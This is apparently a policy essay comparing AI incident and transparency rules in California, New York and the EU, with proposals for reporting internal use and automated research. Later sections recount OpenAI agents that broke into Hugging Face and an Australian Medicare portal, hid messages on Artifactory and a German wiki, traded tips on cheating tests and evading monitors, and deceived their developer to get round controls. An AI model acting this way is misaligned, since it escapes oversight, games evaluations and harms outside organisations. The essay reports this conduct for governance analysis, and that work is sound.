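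The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definitions, required public documents, and rules on redaction and misleading statements as California's law. But it gives a developer only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The 72 hours start when the developer concludes that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't extend the deadline by delaying a formal finding.

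The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has somewhat more power than its Californian counterpart. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement. The office can pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies and write further rules, for example to require more information after an incident. Large developers pay its running costs. They must also file a statement naming their main owners and three contacts before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and the office publishes a list of developers that have filed.

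The Act has no whistleblower section. It exempts incident reports and internal-use reports from records requests, but the exemption for internal-use reports appears to cite the wrong section of the Act, so a journalist might argue that it doesn't cover them.

### The European Union's confidential model report

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce these rules until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The heaviest duties apply to the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching a set amount of computing power, or of learning that it will, so the Commission learns of some models while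 they are still in training. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, but following it is the standard way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI among the signatories.

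Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and, by the time a model goes on the market, a full model report. The report contains all relevant test results, explains how the developer ran and scored the tests, and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. It covers the safeguards and their limits, the security measures, and the access outside evaluators had. It also outlines how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including by using other AI systems. Developers normally update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months.

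A regulator with these documents can check a developer's conclusions. The randomly sampled transcripts are particularly useful, because a developer would find it harder to make them look good than to describe a test in flattering terms.

The Code lets developers redact the model report they send to the AI Office only where national security laws that bind them require it. (A separate rule lets them redact incident reports where other EU law requires it.) The national security exception could matter a good deal, since most of the leading developers are American. If the US government classified its own findings about a model, the developer might have to withhold them from the AI Office.

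Developers have to publish summaries of the framework and the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries leave out anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Developers decide what to remove, but the AI Office has the full version and can compare the two. The Code also lets outside evaluators publish their findings. A developer can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days, and promises not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules.

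The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. After learning that its model was involved, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

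Unlike the American laws, the Code also covers disclosure to companies that build products on a model. Under its transparency chapter, reproduced in Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*, these companies get technical documentation and can ask for more, which they should normally receive within 14 days. The AI Office can also request further documentation. Article 78 of the Act requires recipients to keep what they learn confidential and secure. The Code's protection for employees is vaguer. It lists not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities as one example of a healthy risk culture, alongside others such as anonymous staff surveys.

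| Recipient | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union, under the Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Safety framework and report at deployment, with the developer's cuts | The same, plus a list of large developers that have filed | Summaries where necessary, with the developer's cuts, and a list of systemic-risk models |
| Regulator | Summaries of internal-use risk every three months; incidents within 15 days | The same summaries; incidents within 72 hours; names of main owners | Notice of a large model within two weeks; full framework and model report; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
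| Legislators | Anonymised yearly report on incidents, and any reports the state forwards | Anonymised yearly report from 2028 | Nothing under the Code |
| Companies using the model | What the public gets | What the public gets | Technical documentation |

### One attack under three laws

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

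In Europe, the five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach would have applied, so the AI Office should have had a first report by 25 July. The report would have named the model and the victim and described the harm, the chain of events and OpenAI's response. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their recent incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials didn't give dates, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

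Some lawyers also dispute that the deadline applied, arguing that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, a developer has no duty to report a near miss inside the laboratory, even though a near miss may be the best warning available.

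California's deadline would have been 4 August if the attack was a critical safety incident, but it may not have been one. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. The best argument that it had to be reported is that the agents deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, but such deception qualifies only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it did. New York defines such incidents the same way, so its shorter deadline, which would have been 23 July had the Act been in force, might not have applied either. Under both state laws, hundreds of agents can attack another company without clearly triggering a report, which is a serious weakness.

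If the agents had shut down a hospital's computers and a patient had died, the state laws would clearly have applied. The developer would have had to report the incident to California's office within 15 days and to New York's within 72 hours. If more lives were at risk, it would have had to tell the police or another authority within 24 hours.

None of these reporting rules requires the developer to warn the victim, although other laws, such as data breach laws, may. Hugging Face already knew about the break-in and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out whose agents were responsible.

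### The first year of reporting and enforcement

In California, outsiders can read developers' published frameworks and system cards, but they can't find out how many incidents developers have reported or whether the emergency office acted on them. The filings are confidential, and the first yearly summary isn't due until January 2027.

In late August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. Some of them may have had only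 older models, for which the Act allows more time, but it looks as though many companies did not publish until they could be fined.

These requests are legally binding, and a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model. The fine for poor safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. California's cap, by contrast, does not rise with a company's turnover.

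The companies answered, but on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that both had filed incident reports, but that her staff still lacked an overall picture and wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

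A shorter deadline can't solve this last problem. Under all three laws, the deadline runs from when the developer finds out about an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly can report late without breaking any rule. OpenAI took a week to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own test. The laws would need to set a standard for monitoring as well as for reporting. The Commission's questions in August suggest that it has noticed the problem.

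By November the Commission had requested information but had not announced a fine under these rules. Virkkunen said that such requests always come first and that a formal investigation remained possible. She added that several American states were also investigating.

### Burden, trade secrets and who makes the cuts

Developers object that they must satisfy several governments with different forms and deadlines. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, complaining that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. These objections have some merit. A safety team that has just discovered a break-in has to contain it, and may also have to write to two or three regulators in the same week, before it understands what happened.

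However, the burden is probably modest for companies of this size. According to the California law, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and they can publish a system card instead of a separate report. Developers can correct an early incident report later. New York's amendment also removed many of the differences between the two states' laws. California's emergency office can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard on incidents, but it could hardly judge the White House framework equivalent without a published text.

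The objection about trade secrets is stronger in Europe than in America. The state laws let developers cut secrets from public documents and require them to submit only summaries and short reports confidentially. The EU's AI Office collects full test results, security measures and development plans from most of the world's leading developers, so a spy who broke into its files could learn a great deal about all of them at once. Confidentiality duties don't prevent theft, so the case for the European approach depends partly on how well the AI Office protects its computers.

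Critics worry more about the redactions that developers make themselves. A company could call an embarrassing result a "trade secret" as easily as a valuable method. Anthropic promised to show its full risk report to outside reviewers, which gives some protection, but SB 53 doesn't require such a review. California could fix much of this by letting a state official inspect the full text on request. Developers already have to keep that text for five years, and the state wouldn't have to store another copy if the official read it at the company's offices.

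## Reporting internal use and automated research

California and New York require a public report when a developer gives a new model to outsiders. By then the developer's staff may have spent weeks or months using the model to write training code, produce training data and test other models, including its successor. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used its coding model, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a compromised model, or one with goals its developer didn't intend, could distort safety research, put security holes into code or poison the next model's training data. The model's faults could therefore reach its successor before the public report appears.

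Months after releasing a model, a company could also start letting it launch training runs without approval, and nothing would oblige the company to publish a new report. Charnock and colleagues therefore define an internally deployed model by the work it does. The reports they propose would cover any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if the public can use it too.

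SB 53's quarterly summaries do cover internal use, but the law doesn't specify their contents. Charnock and colleagues try to supply the missing list.

### What a company would report about its internal models

They divide the information into four categories and suggest how much of each should be public.

| Category | Sample questions | For the public | For regulators or trusted third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
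| Capabilities | Is the model a variant of one on sale? How does it score on tests of AI research and programming? What share of internal computing does it use? | Test scores, a rough summary of computing, and the link to public models after a short delay | The link to public models at once, and exact computing figures |
| Usage | What tasks does it do? Does it work alone for minutes, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training system does a human expert review? | A general description of the tasks | Which parts of the training process it works on, and how independently |
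| Safety mitigations | What monitors the model? Have staff tried to make it fool the monitors? | Training methods meant to shape its behaviour, and an outline of the safeguards | The design of the monitors and their known weaknesses |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access? What will it do if the model behaves worryingly? | An outline of the rules and of how staff can raise concerns | Which employees have access, and the details of audits |

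The most useful distinction is between kinds of safety mitigations. Describing how a company trains a model to behave well rarely helps anyone attack it, but describing a monitor might. Outside experts can still usefully examine what is kept confidential. For example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

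For companies that find the whole list too much, Charnock and colleagues pick out four items: the worrying behaviours the company watches for and its planned responses, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, the safeguards in place, and the proportion of changes to the training system that human experts review. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a fuller version of the last item, which would also count the defects reviewers found, may belong in private reports to regulators because it could expose gaps in supervision.

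Companies would report on their use of internal models whenever it changed significantly or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. They would report test scores on a similar schedule, after each major internal model update or every 90 days. A change could count as significant if it invalidated the company's last published safety case. A company whose risks had hardly changed could mostly reaffirm the old case, but would still have to list any new privileged tasks.

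The company would decide for itself whether a change was significant, so the 90-day limit is an important backstop. Charnock and colleagues also think developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could embarrass them later. This seems optimistic, because the record would embarrass a company only if somebody found out what really happened.

### Fourteen ways to measure automated research

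In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) focus on one internal use, the automation of AI research. They ask how much of the research AI does, whether this speeds up progress, and whether people can still supervise it. The "oversight gap" is their term for the difference between the supervision that research needs and what it gets. They also rate how sensitive each of their fourteen metrics would be to disclose.

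| Metric | What it records | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Research tests | How well AI does research tasks | Low |
| 2. Comparison trials | AI alone against people alone and mixed teams | Low to moderate |
| 3. Oversight drills | How often monitors catch an AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate |
| 4. Misalignment tests | Tendencies to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Low to moderate |
| 5. Computing efficiency | The yearly fall in computing needed for a given score | Low to moderate |
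| 6. Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds them up | Low |
| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a training run | High |
| 8. Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including checking AI work | Low to moderate |
| 9. Defects | Faults in AI-generated work, by level of review | Moderate to high |
| 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Moderate to high |
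| 11. Headcount | The number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high |
| 12. Computing use | How much computing goes to each activity | High |
| 13. Capital share | Computing as a percentage of research spending | Moderate |
| 14. Permissions | What AI may do with and without human approval | Moderate to high |

No single metric is very informative. Headcount, for example, could stay high or even rise until automation is nearly complete, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable. But metrics can show a clear problem in combination, such as when a company lets AI make more of its important decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work.

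Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments on high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, computing use and capital share. Data on high-stakes decisions would come from a survey after each one, in which staff would record whether an AI proposed the options, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. A regulator could learn from the answers that people were approving decisions they no longer really made. But the answers would also reveal much about the company's strategy, and staff might play down the AI's part to protect their reputations.

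### Accurate figures that mislead

A company could report the other three metrics accurately and still give the wrong impression.

Capital share is the percentage of research and development spending that goes to computing. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on research staff and everything else, which gives a capital share of 75%. If $2 billion of the computing pays for AI agents that do research, and the company moves that cost into its product budget, the share falls to 67%. Research then looks less automated, even though only the accounts have changed. The share can also rise without any automation, for example if chips cost more or the company is training a bigger model.

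Computing use is the amount of computation that goes to each activity, including the stages of training, testing, experiments, running models for staff and running them for customers. Readers need these amounts as well as the shares, because an activity's share can fall while its amount rises. Suppose the amount for staff doubles from 10 units to 20 in a quarter, while the amount for customers triples from 40 to 120. The staff's share of the two falls from 20% to 14%, so a company that published only the share would report a decline even though its internal use had doubled.

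Subversion incidents are real attempts by AI systems to undermine research, successful or not, by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a back door in code or manipulating a test result. The summary statistic is their number and severity. A company could lower the number by counting only the attempts that did damage, or by monitoring less work. Suppose it finds 30 incidents while monitoring all its agents' work, then 10 while monitoring a fifth of it. The number has fallen by two-thirds even though the rate in the monitored work has risen by two-thirds. The company therefore also needs to report the proportion of work it monitored, which Chan and colleagues don't include in their summary statistic.

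### When industry totals are enough

Chan and colleagues suggest that confidential reports to government could consist of industry-wide totals. They don't argue for this at length, but totals would have two advantages. They would show legislators whether AI research is speeding up across the industry without revealing which company has just moved its computing into automated research. Companies that lag behind would also have less to fear from a published total than from published figures of their own.

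The protection is limited because so few companies build the most advanced models. Each can subtract its own figure from the total, and if there are only three, the result is the combined figure for its two rivals.

Averages also hide outliers. If AI does 60% of the research at one company and 10% at each of four others, the average is 20%, the same as if all five were at 20%. The first case is more worrying because one company may be about to pull far ahead of the others and of its own supervisors. Aggregate figures are probably enough for the public and most legislators, but an office that might have to intervene at a particular company needs the separate figures, which someone has to collect anyway to calculate the aggregate.

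### Filings modelled on company accounts

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, published a plan for such an office on 10 August 2026, according to its *Research* list. The plan followed cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*. The non-profit's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

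The plan borrows from American rules that require listed companies to file accounts every quarter and report important news separately. Each developer would file a confidential report every quarter on the automation of its research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. The quarterly reports would cover four categories of research activity. For each category, the developer would give figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing used for autonomous work. Its own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI replaced, would only supplement these figures.

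Developers would also have to report whether human oversight is meaningful. The plan's test is whether people can and do step in before AI work enters the wider research process, have enough time and information to check it, and really control the AI's decisions. Developers would also report what share of the AI's work people examined. This is a better measure than whether a human approved the work, because an engineer who approves 500 changes in an afternoon has not checked them.

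The regulator could examine a developer whose filing looked wrong, and knowingly false statements would bring penalties. Nobody would be punished for a truthful disclosure alone, which should make companies less afraid of looking for problems. Even after a truthful filing, though, the regulator's findings might lead to stricter reporting duties or show that the developer had broken its own safety framework.

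The public would get company-level summaries in only one category (safety, evaluation and oversight), along with an annual government report on the whole industry. Annual reporting is slow for figures that can change this quickly.

### If research speeds up

Alan Chan also led *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), whose authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper considers a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more and better research. An intelligence explosion would compress years of progress into months or less.

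Whether this happens after full automation depends partly on a quantity called the returns to research effort, or r. Each advance adds to the AI workforce, but further advances become harder to find. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress slows. If r is 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, though they rest on limited data. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

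To estimate r better, researchers need internal data on how companies divide their spending among people, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research. The September paper proposes that governments consider requiring companies to send standard reports on this spending to government and outside auditors. The reports would also cover how much research AI does, how fast the technology is improving, how companies decide to widen internal use, and any incidents. Governments could go further and require independent tests before a company uses a model internally, or place auditors inside the company.

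Every calendar deadline has the same problem. If progress were ten times faster, a company would make about two and a half years of progress at today's pace in 90 days, and more than a month's in even four business days. Reports on material changes would then matter much more than quarterly reports, and an auditor already inside the company would learn of changes before either kind of report arrived.

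### What companies already volunteer

According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Claude "led" about 1% of the company's research and development work early in 2026 and 26% in August, meaning that it completed that work with only high-level human supervision.

Anthropic acknowledged in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development that its own models had made the ratings. Rating so much work by hand would be slow, but using models could bias the figure. A model may rate a similar model's work too generously, and if the company changes the rating model between two dates, part of the rise could come from that change. An index like this also depends on what counts as one piece of work. If a piece can be either a week's experiment or a ten-minute fix,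 the share of pieces could differ a lot from the share of effort.

An outsider could check Claude's scores by having human researchers rate a random sample of the work without seeing them, then comparing the results. METR's staff inside Anthropic might be well placed to do this. Until somebody does, the 26% is good evidence of a rapid rise but weaker evidence of the exact level.

Other companies are vaguer. OpenAI told METR that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and Google said that AI has a role in almost all work that involves writing code, "to different degrees depending on the task". These statements are probably true, but they would be equally true whether AI led 5% or 50% of a company's research. The choice of measure matters a lot, because a company can report either the share of code its AI writes or the share of research it leads, which is much lower in Anthropic's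 figures.

Companies can also stop publishing figures that they report voluntarily. Chan and colleagues note that in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computing they used for the main stage of training. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate automation to investors and to understate it to a government that might intervene, so outsiders can't assume that the errors are all in the same direction.

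### The public or only the government?

Everyone in this debate wants governments to know more. They disagree about how much the public should know as well.

The main argument for confidentiality is competition, including the risk of a race to automate research. Detailed computing figures could reveal a new training run long before the model is released. Companies may also be more candid in private, particularly about monitors that failed.

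The argument about racing is weaker for the headline figure because Anthropic chose to publish its 26%, and every serious rival has seen it. Publishing the same index for all the leading companies, with standard definitions and outside checks, might add some pressure to race. It might also calm a company that thought its rivals were further ahead, and nobody has tested which effect is larger.

Investors already get some public information of this kind. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies report AI incidents and risks in their public filings, and that large private firms lose the exemption that lets them avoid such filings. The proposal focuses on material effects on the business, so it might not cover a fall in the share of AI work that people check. Still, the filings on which Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its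 plan are public.

Confidential reporting also assumes that the government will use the information well. In 2026 the White House stopped its own testing centre from publishing assessments, and it has not published the rules for its model reviews. If the government alone had the figures, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had ignored a warning. Badly written rules could also let a government slow every company except a favourite, according to the September paper. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) links a disclosure framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation to the work of Jay Clayton's task force, which is shaping the government's dealings with developers.

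Companies could publish some of the figures every quarter without much harm: the share of research that AI leads, the share of AI's work that people check, and the number of serious subversion incidents, along with how much work each company monitored. Researchers and legislators could then notice a sudden change at one company. The breakdown of computing by activity, the survey of high-stakes decisions and the details of monitors are more useful to rivals and attackers, so companies should give them to regulators and auditors instead.

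Allied governments would learn little from the confidential part of the American plan because developers would file those reports only with federal authorities. Chan and colleagues suggested in September that countries agree on norms for reporting early warning signs to one another. Without such an agreement, a British minister trying to find out whether an American company had automated most of its research would have to rely on whatever the company or the US government chose to publish.

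## OpenAI's board and its 2026 security incidents: selective and technically true disclosure

Critics have accused OpenAI of telling its overseers and the public too little, or of telling them things that were accurate but left a false impression. These complaints should be kept separate. Disclosure is late if it arrives after the recipient needed it, incomplete if it omits something the recipient would want to know, and misleading if it leads a reasonable recipient to believe something false. A company can mislead people without lying or meaning to deceive, because it may not know what its statement leaves out.

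### What the directors say they were told

In 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI had a duty to the mission of developing AGI for everyone's benefit. On 17 November the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back as chief executive under a mostly new board.

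Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, gave examples on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. She said the board did not know in advance about ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Altman had not told the directors that he owned the company's start-up fund, she said, and had several times given them inaccurate information about its few formal safety processes, so they could hardly judge whether those processes worked.

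Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, gives details of the last complaint. In late 2022, Altman told the board that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested an unreleased version of the model in India without the joint board's approval, and a director heard about this from an employee in a corridor. If Hagey is right, Altman's statement about the approvals was false, whereas the board's complaint about ChatGPT is that nobody told the directors about it.

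Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. That may explain why managers didn't think the launch was worth raising with the board, but it doesn't contradict Toner's account.

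Taylor and Summers also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board removed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and his conduct did not require removal. The summary leaves open whether what Altman told the directors about safety processes was accurate, and OpenAI did not publish the detailed findings.

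Ilya Sutskever, a director and the chief scientist in 2023, testified under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, about a 52-page memo he had written to the independent directors. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever said that most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. His testimony confirms that senior managers had made serious complaints, but it makes the memo weaker evidence for any particular one. The directors had no independent access to the records, so when they stopped trusting the chief executive's account, they had to rely on material another executive had selected.

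### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is much better documented than a boardroom conversation. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes warnings from as early as May. Agents in training had found they could leave notes for each other in Artifactory, a store of software packages they were allowed to use. By 26 May some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed at about that time.

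On 27 June a security alert led staff to ExploitGym, a hacking test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests two days later. According to the company, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

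Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led to an investigation, which found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

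OpenAI was slow to notice the attack, but it publicly disclosed its part in it on 21 July, a day after making the connection.

But the announcement was incomplete. OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering "this anomalous activity internally". The alert of 19 July fits that description, but a reader could easily think that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face as it happened, though the announcement's next paragraph credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. The announcement did not mention the warnings in June and early July, or the message board. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders had disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, so at least some of them knew about the message board by then. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first disclosed the message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference.

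Until then, a reader might have imagined one or two models escaping by themselves, when in fact about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages. The announcement did describe its findings as preliminary, and nothing published so far shows that anyone left these facts out to deceive. Some critics objected more to the tone. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" for presenting the break-in as a partnership with its victim.

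OpenAI also let outside investigators into its offices. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days there, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI had announced in July that the agents were after the test's answers, but this looks like an ordinary early mistake.

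OpenAI set the limits of the review. It covered 26 June to 13 July and seven questions about the agents, none of which was about whether staff should have acted on the earlier warnings. It also excluded agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the outline of the terms, but METR could state at the top of its report whether any important cuts remained unexplained, and it stated that none did. METR's report is therefore good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's account of its own response remains largely unchecked.

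### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched records of billions of earlier agent runs for similar cases. It found that in June an agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The disclosures of the two incidents differed greatly.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
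| OpenAI learns its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of OpenAI's part | 21 July, from OpenAI | Late September, from the prime minister |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the second timeline from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages presented to the Australian parliament on 23 November. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into Services Australia's Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

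OpenAI's notice was an email about a "security vulnerability", sent to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. It described in some detail how the model had run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file, and said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records. OpenAI sent the email 29 days after recording the incident, and during that time anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. OpenAI had already shown in July that it could warn an outside organisation quickly, when it told the makers of Artifactory about a flaw in their product a day after discovering the compromise.

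The Australian government then had its own delays. Services Australia noticed the email almost 36 hours later, took the portal offline on 15 September, and rated the incident as low impact. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until 19 September. Services Australia's head of information security also wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his saying that staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts rather than ministers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite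 at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as having learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI had recently notified New South Wales of another incident within 48 hours.

The Medicare disclosure was late. Kwon's explanation may be accurate, and neither his testimony nor the released emails show that the company delayed to avoid embarrassment. The agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, as Kwon agreed at the hearing.

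By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. On 28 July it had written of "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials on other services. Both statements can be true, because the July statement covered only one kind of access and only "our review to date". But anyone who relied on the July statement in September would have badly underestimated the problem.

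### The German wiki and a new reporting framework

OpenAI kept another incident quiet until journalists found it. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company's agents used a nearly abandoned programming wiki as a message board for about two months, swapping tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers took this as a sign that employees had found out.

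Reuters reported in September that some OpenAI employees had known about the incident for weeks and said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI then confirmed the incident and denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but did not reveal what it had known or when. Two congressmen, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had already asked the company whether it knew of cases like the Hugging Face attack, and Ryan said it had refused to answer. When a company openly refuses, the questioner at least knows that an answer is missing. The European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki but would not give the report's date, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission knew before Congress did.

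It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki doesn't fit neatly into either category.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of models doing things nobody intended. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI as conceding that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Any employee can now flag an incident, but the safety teams decide whether the public should hear about it.

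Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives a target of six business days for an incident that is ready to disclose and twelve for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex investigations have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that this last group is meant particularly for cases involving third parties, and that OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen into it. The framework therefore sets no deadline for the cases where people most urgently need a warning. Two days after the launch, an Australian minister's aide was using news reports about the framework to work out whether OpenAI was about to make the Medicare breach public.

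### When silence reveals bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied when sellers can gain by withholding evidence of quality that they cannot fake. Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely, and everyone knows that the scores exist. If all developers stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average of 0.5, so any developer with a higher score would publish it. Outsiders would then take silence to mean a score below 0.5, or 0.25 on average, so developers above 0.25 would publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. Outsiders can therefore treat silence as a score of zero, and no law is needed to reveal the scores.

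In 1985, Ronald Dye modeled disclosure when outsiders don't know whether any evidence exists. Suppose there is a 25% chance, called *q*, that a developer never ran the test, and that a developer who didn't run it can't prove that. A silent developer might then be hiding a bad score or have nothing to report.

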